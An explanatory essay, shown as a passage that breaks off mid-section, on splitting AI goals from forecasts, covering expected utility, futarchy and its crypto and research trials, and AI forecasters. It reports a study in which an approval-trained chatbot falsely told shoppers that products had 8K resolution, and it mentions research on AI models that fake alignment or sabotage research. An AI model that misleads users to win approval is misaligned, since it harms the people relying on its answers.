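# Separating value specification from belief estimation in AI objective design

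## What does it mean to separate an AI's goals from its predictions?

An AI system's objective is the standard it uses to choose its actions. One way to design an objective is to separate value specification from belief estimation. *Value specification* means stating which outcomes are better than which, and by how much. *Belief estimation* means estimating how likely each outcome is under each available action. In a *split* design, people specify the values, and a separate process, such as a forecasting model or a betting market, estimates the likelihoods.

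Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has separated goals from predictions on paper since at least the 1940s. The economist Robin Hanson turned this idea into a proposal for government in *Futarchy* (2000). Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would pick the policies likely to raise it. Hanson's slogan, "vote on values, but bet on beliefs", applies fairly directly to AI. An AI system that plans a city's buses needs both goals and forecasts, and these can come from different sources.

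### The rule for choosing

Decision theorists describe a choice in four terms. An *action* is something the decision-maker can do. An *outcome* is a way things might turn out. A *probability* is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an outcome is if the decision-maker takes a certain action, and a *utility* is a number for how good that outcome would be. The standard rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets it out, is to choose the action with the highest expected utility:

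EU(action) = Σ P(outcome given action) × U(outcome)

The formula multiplies the probability of each possible outcome under the action by that outcome's utility, then adds up the results. U is the value specification and P is the belief estimate, so the formula already represents values and beliefs as separate terms.

The "by how much" in the definition of value specification matters, and an example about an umbrella in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes it plain. The chance of rain is 0.6. A walker who takes the umbrella stays dry but has to carry it, which has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. A walker who leaves it at home gets either a soaking (utility 0) or a dry walk with free hands (utility 10). Taking it scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Now change the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8. The order of the outcomes is the same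 and so is the forecast, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4. A bare ranking of outcomes is therefore too little to go on whenever the outcomes are uncertain. (The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Doubling every utility, or adding 7 to each, never changes the advice.)

The rule doesn't specify where U and P should come from, so they can come from two different sources. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, decision theory in its usual form sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable, and covers only how desires and beliefs should fit together.

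There are also alternatives to expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of how to pursue given ends, and lists four challenges to it: infinite values, goods that can't be readily compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Someone who prefers an alternative could probably still separate goals from predictions, but if the rule has an adjustable level of risk aversion, there is also the question of who sets it.

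### A city chooses a bus plan

Suppose a city's AI system is comparing two bus plans. Its belief estimates are that Plan A would save passengers 900 hours a week, with 3 expected injuries a week, and that Plan B would save 600 hours, with 1 expected injury. "Expected" here means a probability-weighted average, so an even chance of 2 or 4 injuries comes to 3.

The value specification is a single number, the hours saved that the city would give up to prevent one injury. If the council chooses 100, each plan's score is its hours saved minus 100 for every expected injury, and A wins by 600 to 500. The score is linear in hours and injuries, so their averages are enough to calculate expected utility. Two different changes can reverse the result.

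| Hours per injury | Injuries forecast for A | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 600 | 500 | A |
| 200 | 3 | 300 | 400 | B |
| 100 | 5 | 400 | 500 | B |

In the middle row, the council counts an injury as worth 200 hours, and the forecast is unchanged. In the bottom row, the council's value is back to 100 hours, but the forecaster now expects 5 injuries from plan A. With the original forecasts, the plans tie when an injury is worth 150 hours. With the original value of 100 hours, they tie when the forecast for plan A is 4 injuries.

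A resident who learns only that the city picked plan B cannot tell which of the two changes happened, and each calls for a different response. A resident who thinks the forecast is wrong should bring accident data, but one who thinks 200 hours is too much to give up should lobby the council instead.

Economists run into this problem whenever they try to infer people's preferences from their choices. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) points out that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. One of its illustrations is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal, with both getting nothing if it is rejected. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists had taken this as a sign that people care about fairness. Manski worked through six imaginary proposers, combining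 two sets of preferences (one selfish, one fair-minded) with three sets of expectations about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six offer half, including two selfish proposers who think a lower offer is too likely to be rejected.

Manski's solution was to ask people for their probabilities directly instead of guessing them, and to use the answers alongside data on their choices. Separating an AI's goals from its predictions applies a similar idea at the design stage. Designers obtain the two separately, so nobody has to infer them from the final decision.

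### What a fused design does instead

In a *fused* design, one signal reflects both what people want and what they expect. In the simplest version, a rater approves or rejects a plan. A rater might reject plan A because they think avoiding an injury is worth more than 150 hours, because they expect more than 4 injuries, or because they hold a milder combination of both views. The AI system receives the same "no" in every case.

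This is close to how companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, often by picking the better of two, and training pushes the model towards outputs that people favour. The method is attractive because many people who couldn't assign a number to the harm of an injury can still recognise a plan they dislike. But when the quality of an output depends on what happens later, the rater has to make a forecast, and the AI's own words can influence it.

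In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what follows from this. They trained two versions of a small shopping chatbot, one on ratings given at the end of the conversation and the other on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulation of how the purchase turned out. A larger language model stood in for the human raters during training. Then 200 people used the chatbots in a simulated shop. Each person had a requirement to meet, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking.

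At the end of the conversation, people rated the two chatbots about equally, giving the approval-trained one 3.74 out of 5 and the other 3.69. After the buyers found out whether the product met their requirement, the approval-trained chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the other's stayed about the same at 3.71. The regret rate, which the researchers measured by whether buyers kept or returned the product, was 0.64 for the approval-trained chatbot and 0.23 for the other. In one of the paper's marketplace examples, a model trained on immediate ratings tells a customer that two products have 8K resolution when neither does.

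The shoppers had the same requirements at both ratings but knew more about the outcome at the second, so the rating presumably fell from 3.74 to 2.65 mostly because it no longer depended on a mistaken forecast. This is one narrow task with a small model, and the size of the effect may differ in other settings. But any system that earns approval through people's expectations seems to have an incentive to raise them. Even the better-performing chatbot did not fully separate goals from predictions. Its raters no longer had to predict anything, but they still gave a single score.

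### The case for splitting

The main argument for treating goals and predictions differently is that only predictions can be checked against what happens. If the city's forecaster expects 3 injuries a week from plan A and the hospitals count 5 a week for a year, the forecast was too low. No injury count could show in the same way that 100 hours was the wrong value. Councillors might change their minds after seeing the casualties, but they would be revising a judgment, and there is no official figure to check the new judgment against either.

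A common tool for this grading is the Brier score, which Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) use to compare AI forecasters in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. It is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better. The score is useful because forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance and reports 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 instead gives an expected score of 0.25, no better than answering 0.5 to every question.

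A good average score is not quite enough, however. Wang and colleagues point out that a forecaster can be good at telling likely events from unlikely ones and still be overconfident, while a decision that weighs outcomes by their probability needs the probabilities themselves to be right. In the bus example, a forecaster who correctly ranked A as the more dangerous plan, but put its injuries at 3 when the true figure was 5, would have led the city to choose the wrong plan.

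AI systems are now good enough at forecasting to make the division practical. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. The human data date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a similar result from a direct contest, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within the noise. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been about 20 points.

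AI forecasts still leave much room for error. Wang and colleagues found that their leading agents matched market prices on the 54 questions that had a market, but on about a quarter of all 287 questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant answer of 0.5. The expected-utility rule also requires the probability of an outcome *given an action*. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the tasks on which AI forecasters have not yet proven themselves. These forecasts are also harder to grade, because a city that carries out plan A never finds out how many injuries plan B would have caused.

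Another argument is that knowing more about outcomes doesn't give someone the authority to decide what matters. A traffic engineer may know better than anyone how many people a bus plan will injure, but that doesn't mean the engineer should decide how much delay the rest of the city must accept to prevent an injury. The engineer's opinion on that is one among many, and accuracy is no better reason to let a forecasting model decide. Hanson adds a more practical worry that experts given the whole decision might do what is good for themselves, and that once in power they would soon stop being the relevant experts. In Clearer Thinking's *Systems of governance built on prediction markets (with Robin Hanson)* (2023), a podcast interview, Hanson said that every decision has to combine information with values, and that democracy handles the information poorly. Hanson wants to change how governments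 gather information and leave the handling of values alone.

Finally, separating goals from predictions lets people inspect and correct one without changing the other. If plan A turns out to injure 5 people a week, the city replaces the forecast and keeps its 100-hour figure. If a new council prefers 200 hours, it changes that number and can still use every existing forecast. In the fused design, either change would require new verdicts from the raters, which might also differ from the old ones in unintended ways.

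*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a decision assistant that shows some of this benefit. A farmer deciding what to plant describes a goal, the possible crops, and some background on yields and climate. A language model then lists the unknowns that could affect the goal, forecasts each of them, constructs a utility function from the farmer's description, and picks the crop with the highest expected utility. This raised accuracy by up to 40% over competing methods on farming and investment problems. Liu and colleagues also stress that users can inspect the forecasts and utilities to see why the assistant made its choice, and improve whichever component is at fault. The split is only partial, because the language model also supplies the utilities by ranking sample outcomes in light of the stated goal. A farmer who wanted to keep control of the values would have to check those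 rankings.

Forecasts kept separate from goals can also serve people who want different things. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) gives the example of an investor who wants to know what a real-estate expert believes about future house prices. The investor has a different decision to make, so needs only the expert's belief and does not care whether the expert plans to buy a house. Similarly, two cities that disagree sharply about how much weight to give injuries could share one traffic model.

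There are four possible problems with separating an AI's goals from its predictions. Values and beliefs may be so entangled that nobody can state one without implicitly including the other. The estimates may be biased, either because a forecast conditional on an action doesn't show what the action would cause, or because someone with a stake in the decision distorts it. An AI system that optimizes hard for a measured objective may raise the measurement without improving what people cared about. And whoever controls the definition of that measure may control most of what the system does.

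## How does futarchy divide the work, and what happened where it was tried?

In the short manifesto of 2000, Hanson gave the name "futarchy" to government by voting on values and betting on beliefs. Most of the detail comes from a longer paper, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000), which Hanson began the same year and published in the *Journal of Political Philosophy* in 2013.

### From proposal to law

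Elected representatives would define a *welfare metric*, a measurable quantity that stands for what people want, and public agencies would measure it after the event. Hanson calls this metric GDP+, because GDP is the natural place to start. A very simple version takes the square root of GDP in each period and averages it over the indefinite future, discounting later periods by a few percent a year. Averaging over time keeps one good year from making up for many bad ones. The square root makes an extra billion dollars count for more in a lean period than in a rich one. Representatives could also calculate the metric separately for different groups and add up the results, or include lifespan, leisure, environmental quality and happiness. They could protect basic rights by giving violations a large negative weight.

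Anyone could then propose a policy by paying a fee. Hanson's illustrative figure is $100,000, and the proposer would receive ten times that amount if the policy passed. Traders would bet on the value of the welfare metric in two markets, one for the case where the country adopts the policy and one for the case where it does not. If the price in the first market were clearly higher, the policy would become law.

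"Clearly" needs a definition because prices fluctuate. Hanson suggests requiring a price gap of at least twice the bid-ask spread (the difference between the best offers to buy and to sell), averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. Traders could also veto a policy if they expected it to look harmful under the welfare metric as representatives will define it a year later. Courts could still reject a policy that violated constitutional rights.

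Politicians would therefore argue about what belongs in the metric, and markets would replace their votes on policy questions such as whether to cut a tariff or build a railway.

### One bet, with and without a refund

The markets use *called-off bets*, which the exchange refunds unless a stated condition is met. Suppose the city currently runs bus plan B and someone proposes switching to plan A. The council's metric is still the passenger hours saved each week minus 100 for every injury, which the city will measure over the following year. An exchange offers a contract that pays $1 for every 10 points of the metric. On the original forecasts, plan A scores 600 and plan B scores 500, so the contract trades at $60 in the market for adopting plan A and at $50 in the market for keeping plan B. The city would switch because the price is higher in the market for plan A.

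A bus driver who knows the junctions on the new route expects plan A to cause 5 injuries a week, not 3. The score would then be 400 and the contract would pay only $40. The driver sells a contract to another trader for $60 in the adoption market. If the hours saved turn out as forecast, these are the possible results:

| City's decision | Injuries per week | Contract pays | Driver (seller) | Buyer |
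|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts plan A | 5 | $40 | Gains $20 | Loses $20 |
| Adopts plan A | 3 | $60 | Breaks even | Breaks even |
| Adopts plan A | 1 | $80 | Loses $20 | Gains $20 |
| Keeps plan B | Any number | Bet called off | Returns the $60 | Gets the $60 back |

The refund in the last row is what makes the price a conditional estimate. Neither trader needs to think about what would happen under plan B, because the bet doesn't count in that case. The price they agree on reflects only what they expect if the city adopts plan A. (It may still be a poor guide to what plan A would *cause*, if the decision itself reveals something that the traders didn't know.)

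Hanson also describes an equivalent method that needs no refunds. A bank takes $1 and issues two tickets, one that pays $1 if the city adopts plan A and one that pays $1 if it does not. The bank runs no risk, since exactly one ticket will pay. Traders in the adoption market use adoption tickets as their money. If the city keeps plan B, everything in that market becomes worthless, but everyone who bought a pair of tickets still has the non-adoption ticket, which pays $1.

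The driver's bet shows a weakness in the incentives. If enough traders come to share the driver's view, the adoption price falls towards $40, below the $50 for plan B, and the city keeps plan B. If the driver was right, this is a good decision. But the exchange then calls off the driver's bet, so the driver makes no profit on the information that changed the decision. Someone who spent money investigating a bad plan would not recover it if their trades led the city to reject the plan.

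The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange at the University of Iowa, have offered conditional markets of this kind since 1996. Their prices can be combined to estimate a party's share of the vote given each possible opponent. According to Hanson, the 1996 prices implied that Bob Dole was a weak Republican candidate against Bill Clinton and that at every point some other candidate was expected to do better. The Republicans nominated Dole anyway and lost, though nobody can know how the alternatives would have done.

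### How well do Hanson's assumptions hold up?

Hanson thinks futarchy is attractive if democracies fail largely because they don't make enough use of the available information, if speculative markets are the best known institution for gathering that information, and if people can tell afterward which nations have done well.

To support the claim about democracies, Hanson points to how little voters know. For example, only 29% of US adults could name their member of Congress. Expert and public opinion also differ in consistent ways, and policy on tariffs and immigration often seems closer to public opinion than to expert advice. Hanson's broadest evidence is the huge variation in economic growth between countries, which Hanson attributes largely to policies that relevant experts knew were bad.

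This is suggestive, but other explanations fit much of it. Hanson's own paper cites the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, who found that collective public opinion is stable and responds sensibly to new information on most domestic matters. Voters' random errors can cancel out in a large electorate. A bad policy can also survive because it benefits a powerful group, even if everyone in government knows it is bad. Hanson accepts that such failures occur, but finds it hard to imagine nations adopting bad policies nearly as often if everyone knew they were bad. That is an intuition, and some of his evidence seems to point the other way. Case studies suggest that governments often use academic experts to justify decisions they have already made. If so, more information wouldn't help unless something forced governments to act on it. Futarchy would force them, which might be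 a better argument for it than voters' ignorance.

The claim about markets has much more evidence behind it. Hanson lists cases where racetrack odds beat racing experts, orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts, and election markets beat major national polls at predicting US presidential results in 451 of 596 comparisons. At Hewlett-Packard, betting markets beat the official forecasts of printer sales 6 times out of 8.

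The Hewlett-Packard result could easily be luck, since someone tossing a coin would win at least 6 of 8 contests about one time in seven. There are many more election comparisons, but they cover only a handful of elections, so they are far from independent. The size of the errors is perhaps more informative. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports that the Iowa markets' election-eve forecasts had an average error of 1.33 percentage points, and that the markets significantly outperformed polls more than 100 days before an election.

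Markets can do this even though many of their traders are biased. In the election markets that Hanson describes, traders in general expected their favoured candidate to win. But those who posted offers, rather than accepting other people's, invested twice as much and made one-sixth as many errors. A market gives these traders more influence because they invest more, whereas a poll counts everyone equally.

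More recent elections support the same conclusion, with some exceptions. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared markets with poll-based models in the last month of the 2024 US campaign. In Pennsylvania, the betting exchange Polymarket had an average Brier score of 0.181, against 0.226 for The Economist's model (lower is better). Kalshi, another exchange, was more accurate than every poll-based model in the state and Senate races. In Michigan, however, the best score was 0.250, the same as a constant forecast of 0.5 would have earned. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and attracted little money, also did worse.

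That last result matters for futarchy because most proposed laws would interest far fewer traders than a presidential election does. But low-volume markets can still be accurate. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes an analysis by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 election cycle. PredictIt, a low-volume exchange that had historically limited each position to $850, got 93% of its markets right. Hanson also cites laboratory markets that aggregated information well with four traders exchanging $4 over four minutes. These results leave unclear how well a thin market on an obscure regulation would do, which may depend on whether the few people trading know the subject.

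Long delays are another difficulty. A bet on GDP+ might take decades to pay out, and few people want to leave their money idle for that long. Hanson proposes making the bets in shares of a stock index fund or in inflation-indexed bonds instead of cash, so that the stake earns a return while the trader waits.

Accurate forecasts may also fail to improve decisions. In 2007 Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars argued that prediction markets could substantially improve public and private decision-making, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the movement's nearly $100 million in funding for forecasting has produced no tangible gains. A supporter of futarchy could reply that nobody had to act on those forecasts, whereas the government in a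 futarchy would have to act on the market price. But this requirement would also remove the official who might have noticed that the price was wrong.

On recognising national success, Hanson observes that people in Sweden are clearly more satisfied with their lives, on average, than people in Ethiopia, even if nobody could tell a random Ethiopian what to eat for lunch. Hanson also notes that economists already recommend policies because statistical studies suggest that they raise GDP. Traders can read the same studies, so Hanson argues that anyone who trusts the studies should be willing to trust a market estimate of a policy's effect on GDP.

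The comparison with Ethiopia shows that people can recognise very large differences, but most policies have small effects. If a new law will raise the metric by 0.1%, and the metric often moves by 2% for unrelated reasons, a trader who knows the law's effect will still win or lose the bet mostly by luck. Traders would have less reason to research such a law, and the gap between the two prices might never become clear enough to pass it. The assumption therefore seems safe for major reforms but doubtful for routine policies.

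Hanson presents futarchy as an engineering project and says he aims only to justify the next prototype. Tests would begin with simulations and laboratory experiments, then move to companies, then to an agency such as a central bank, and only much later to a nation. A company might, for example, run one market on its share price if it dismisses the chief executive and another on the price if it does not. Hanson also helped design the Policy Analysis Market, an early government project that would have estimated trends in the Middle East under different US policy choices. The project ended in July 2003 after critics labelled it "terrorism futures".

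### Optimism's grants

Most of the later trials took place in cryptocurrency. Bankless' *The Beauty of Futarchy* credits Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, with championing the idea there since 2014. The trial with the clearest measure of forecast error is a grants contest that Optimism, another cryptocurrency network, ran in 2025.

A Grants Council normally decides which software projects Optimism funds. For this contest, the council and a set of markets each chose five projects from the same list of 22. Each chosen project would receive 100,000 OP, Optimism's token. The welfare metric was growth in *total value locked* (TVL), the dollar value of the cryptocurrency that users have deposited in a project. Optimism counted deposits across the Superchain, a family of networks that run on its software, and measured the change over the 84 days from 20 March to 12 June.

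The forecasters bet with play tokens, so they couldn't lose money, but Optimism promised real OP to those with the highest winnings. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 people made 5,898 trades, after the organisers filtered out 4,122 suspected bots. Almost nine in ten forecasters were new to Optimism's governance.

The markets selected these five projects:

| Project | Forecast growth in TVL | Grants Council's rank |
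|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 2 |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 6 |
| Avantis | $44 million | Outside the top 10 |
| Polynomial | $41.2 million | Outside the top 10 |

The five forecasts add up to about $239 million, almost eight times the actual growth, which was about $31 million according to a comment below Optimism's findings. Rocket Pool, the favourite, had no TVL on the Superchain by the end. Optimism thinks there was some confusion about whether deposits of Rocket Pool's token in other projects would count.

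The choice of projects went better. Together, the markets' five picks grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's initial top five. The difference came mainly from Balancer & Beets, which had missed the council's top five by one point. The markets picked the two best performers, but also the worst project that either method chose. Optimism concludes that the markets did at least as well as the council, but warns that the two groups differed by only three projects.

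Forecasts this wrong can still produce a decent selection, because a decision needs only the ranking to be right. If every forecast had been $40 million too high, the ranking would have been the same. But the errors were not that uniform, as Rocket Pool shows, and the forecasts near the cutoff were close together, so it would be unwise to read much into where the cutoff fell. Only $3.8 million separated the fifth project from the tenth, while the forecasts for the five winners were too high by about $42 million on average. Polynomial received a grant and Silo did not, though both had a rounded forecast of $41.2 million.

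Optimism suspects that play money was partly to blame, because forecasters lost no real money by inflating their predictions. It also suggests that the markets' starting level may have anchored estimates, and that some participants may have traded to influence the grants. However, *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) argues that real stakes are unnecessary, based on 25 years of work with prediction markets and an early experiment. The prizes might have been a bigger problem. According to Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025), 75% of a forecaster's score depended on percentage profit and 25% on the number of tokens won. Someone who has free tokens and can win a prize by finishing near the top has much more reason to gamble than to be accurate.

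The trial also left out half of Hanson's design, which would compare each project's estimated growth with a grant to its estimated growth without one. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* notes that forecasters had to estimate each project's growth *if* it received a grant. The ranking used only that estimate. Suppose one project would grow by $50 million with or without a grant, and another would grow by $30 million with a grant and not at all without one. Under Optimism's ranking, the first would get the grant, even though it would grow just as much without it.

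The metric and the comparison group also drew criticism. A participant in Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* thread objected that TVL moved mostly because cryptocurrency prices changed, not because the grants attracted new deposits. A council member complained that the council had received little more than a list of names, when it normally studies detailed plans. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual process. The trial is decent evidence that these forecasters were bad at predicting amounts, but only weak evidence about whether markets or committees choose better grants.

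### MetaDAO's token prices

MetaDAO has used futarchy with real money since November 2023. It is a platform on the Solana cryptocurrency network for *decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs), which manage shared money through rules written in software. In most DAOs, people vote in proportion to the tokens they own, whereas on MetaDAO traders bet on whether a proposal will raise the price of the organisation's token.

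Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* explains the procedure with an imaginary DAO that wants to cut its payments to users by 70%. The proposal opens a PASS market and a FAIL market, which work much like Hanson's tickets. Trading lasts three days by default, according to Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview*, and the software then compares the average price in each market over that period. If the threshold is 3% and the token averages $1.00 in the FAIL market, it must average more than $1.03 in the PASS market for the proposal to pass. If the proposal passes, the trades in the FAIL market are void.

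The token price is unusually easy to use as a welfare metric. Anyone can see it at any moment, it is already in dollars, and no agency has to calculate it. MetaDAO can also settle the bets immediately, because the winning traders receive real tokens or cash. GDP+ would have none of these advantages. Nobody measures a separate outcome later, so there is no forecast error to compare with Optimism's. The design assumes that everyone wants a higher token price, so MetaDAO's traders don't vote on values in Hanson's sense.

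The markets have grown, though unevenly. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counted 62 decisions in nine DAOs by early 2025. The 10,318 trades since May 2024 totaled only $2.26 million, about $219 each. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* put trading on proposals at $3.6 million in the last quarter of 2025, up from $205,000 the quarter before. MetaDAO's revenue then fell almost 80% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*, although a rival was preparing to bring a similar system to Ethereum. These figures show that people will trade in such markets, which was not obvious beforehand, but they don't show whether the decisions were good. Early on, someone spent $250,000 trying to push through a purchase of cheap tokens and failed, according to Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*.

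The hardest case so far is Ranger Finance, a trading platform that raised $8 million through MetaDAO in January 2026 by selling tokens at $0.80 each. The price soon fell below that. On 3 March, token holders proposed liquidating the company's treasury and returning the money to themselves. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Liquidation Divides Opinions on Futarchic Markets* reported that they accused the team of misstating its 2025 revenue to attract investors. Blockworks Research put the gap between the PASS and FAIL prices at about 7% during the trading, above the required 3%. The proposal passed after three days, and $5.04 million was withdrawn from the treasury and trading pools to be returned to token holders.

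Ranger then closed. According to SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down After Delayed Funding, Treasury Liquidation & Drift Exploit*, co-founder Barrett Williams said that employees, contributors and vendors would not receive everything they were owed. Williams blamed the liquidation, which he said disrupted the company's budget, and a large theft from a partner platform. Ranger might have failed anyway, since Williams also said it had only about two months of funding after the sale.

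Supporters of the system saw the liquidation as proof that token holders can get their money out when a team disappoints them. Critics thought uninformed traders had made a costly decision. The traders may well have been right that liquidation was better for token holders, and judging this probably took little forecasting, since they could count the cash in the treasury. But the token price gave no separate weight to unpaid wages. Under Hanson's design, representatives could have included unpaid wages in the welfare metric if someone had thought of it in advance.

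### Choosing AI safety projects

A third trial used markets to choose research. Geodesic, an AI safety startup, was due to mentor students in the Cambridge AI Safety Hub's Mentorship for Alignment Research Students programme (MARS). Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) invited the public to bet on nine proposals, split into three groups with different mentors. Geodesic would carry out the proposal with the best forecast in each group. One proposal was to study whether an AI model that pretends to share its trainers' goals keeps its original ones, and another was to build a public dataset for studying AI systems that sabotage research. The markets ran on Manifold, where people mostly bet with play money.

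Research has no equivalent of a token price, so Geodesic used the average of five yes-or-no measures. Two were whether the project would produce a post on the discussion site LessWrong with at least 50 upvotes, and whether it would produce one with at least 150. The other three were whether the project would produce a paper within nine months, whether a top machine-learning conference would accept the paper, and whether the paper would receive at least 10 citations within a year. Geodesic said these measures were good enough for the experiment but not necessarily the best measures of research.

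Even a simple average involves value judgments that are easy to miss. The conference and citation bets count only if a paper exists. A risky project might have a 20% chance of producing a paper and, if it does, a 90% chance of meeting each of the other two goals, for an average of 67% across the three paper measures. A safer project might have a 90% chance of producing a paper and then a 50% chance of meeting each of the other goals, for an average of 63%. The risky project scores higher, although its chance of ending with an accepted paper is 18%, against 45% for the safer one. A funder might prefer the risky project, but should know that the formula favours it.

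The research began in December 2025, and the citation count for a paper published at the nine-month deadline runs until September 2027. By then there will be at most 15 results, five for each of three projects, and many of them will depend on one another. That is too few to judge whether the traders were well calibrated.

There will also be no results for the six rejected proposals, which is a general feature of futarchy. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) explains that when traders do not favour a policy, its market shuts down because the outcome they were betting on can no longer occur. Optimism could at least observe how the projects it turned down grew without a grant. But a research project that nobody carries out has no upvotes or citations to count, so Geodesic cannot find out whether it rejected the best proposal in a group based on the markets.

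## How could an AI system be built with the same division?

Hanson's rules don't require the traders to be human. If AI systems forecast better than people, they could do the betting while voters keep control of the welfare metric. This is the most direct way to apply Hanson's division to AI, but there are at least two others, and neither needs a market.

| Design | Who supplies the values | What supplies the estimates | What joins them |
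|---|---|---|---|
| Competing forecasters | People who define a metric or judge a sample of cases | AI systems, and anyone else who enters | A fixed rule that follows the market price or the best-scoring forecasters |
| Predictor with a guardrail | Designers who list harms and set a risk limit | One AI that its developers train only to predict | Program code that blocks outputs above the limit |
| Verified plans | People who write a formal specification | A mathematical model of the world | A checker that accepts only plans with a valid proof |

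Small pilots with competing forecasters have already begun. The other two designs exist mostly on paper.

### AI forecasters and human judges

Vitalik Buterin argued for AI traders in a February 2025 essay, *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. In the bus example, AI systems would bet in the markets for plan A and plan B, alongside any people who wanted to. The AI systems would help forecast injuries so that the council didn't have to, but they would have no say in what an injury is worth.

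Buterin mainly argues that checking a metric is easier than predicting it. A council can count the accidents on a new bus route once buses are running, even if it couldn't have predicted the number. So the council doesn't need to understand how an AI arrived at its forecast, or even trust it. An AI that forecasts badly loses money, and with it the ability to move prices. This gives people a practical way to supervise a system that has more knowledge than they do. It works best when the result arrives soon and people can measure it honestly. Residents' happiness in thirty years, for example, would be slow and difficult to check.

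AI traders might also help with thin markets. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes trying a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch that took five minutes and $8 of credits to produce a forecast with 212 sources. At that price, a forecast for each bus plan would cost $16, making it affordable to research policies too minor to interest a human trader. If an AI's bets led the city to reject a bad plan, those bets would still be called off, like the bus driver's, but the AI's owner would have lost only the few dollars spent on research.

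Many things people care about have no official statistic, though a careful person could judge each case given enough time. Buterin's essay describes *distilled human judgement* for such cases. Suppose a teacher has 1,000 essays to grade and time for only 100. Several AI models grade all 1,000, and the teacher grades 100 of them. The model that comes closest to the teacher on those 100 supplies the grades for the rest. The models' makers don't know which essays the teacher will read, so they need models that grade all of them well.

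The main pilot, Deep Funding, divides money among the open-source software that the Ethereum network depends on. The list contains about 4,300 code repositories, far too many for the 50 to 70 jurors to study. Each juror instead compares two repositories at a time, and says which is more important to a third project and by how much. Competing models assign a weight to every repository, and the organisers score them on how well their weights match the jurors' comparisons:

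Error = Σ [ln(weight of A / weight of B) − ln(juror's ratio)]²

Suppose a juror thinks that repository A is four times as important as repository B. A model that gives A a weight of 2% and B a weight of 1% has a ratio of 2, so its error is (ln 2 − ln 4)² = 0.48. A model with weights of 8% and 1% has a ratio of 8, and its error is also 0.48. The logarithm makes halving the juror's ratio as bad as doubling it, and the error is the same whichever repository the juror names first. A model that gets the order backwards, with B four times as important as A, has an error of 7.69.

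Choosing the formula is also partly a choice about values, because it determines how to combine the answers of jurors who disagree. If one juror gives a ratio of 2 and another gives 8, the total error using squared differences is lowest at a ratio of 4, which neither juror chose. With absolute differences, any ratio between 2 and 8 would do equally well.

A later version, described by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta in *Deep Funding*, turns the contest into a market where bots, models and human traders bet on the value a jury would give a repository. Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market* reports a simpler trial, in which traders predicted how the company's chief technology officer would rate 16 films. The officer evaluated only five of them, and a trial that small can test little beyond the software.

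Distilled human judgement does not quite reproduce Hanson's division between values and beliefs. In futarchy, traders estimate facts such as the number of injuries, whereas here the models estimate what a person would say. The contest leaves judging to people and extrapolation to models, but each judgement still combines values and beliefs. A juror who calls A four times as important as B is relying on both a view of what matters and a belief about what would break if A disappeared. A model that imitates the juror perfectly will also reproduce any mistake in that belief.

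### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Traders can have reasons to move a price besides being right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a design called Scientist AI that is supposed to have no ulterior motives, since it would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it. According to LawZero, understanding of the world, however deep, can be separated from preferences about how the world unfolds. This is close to Hanson's slogan, but applied to the inside of a machine instead of a government.

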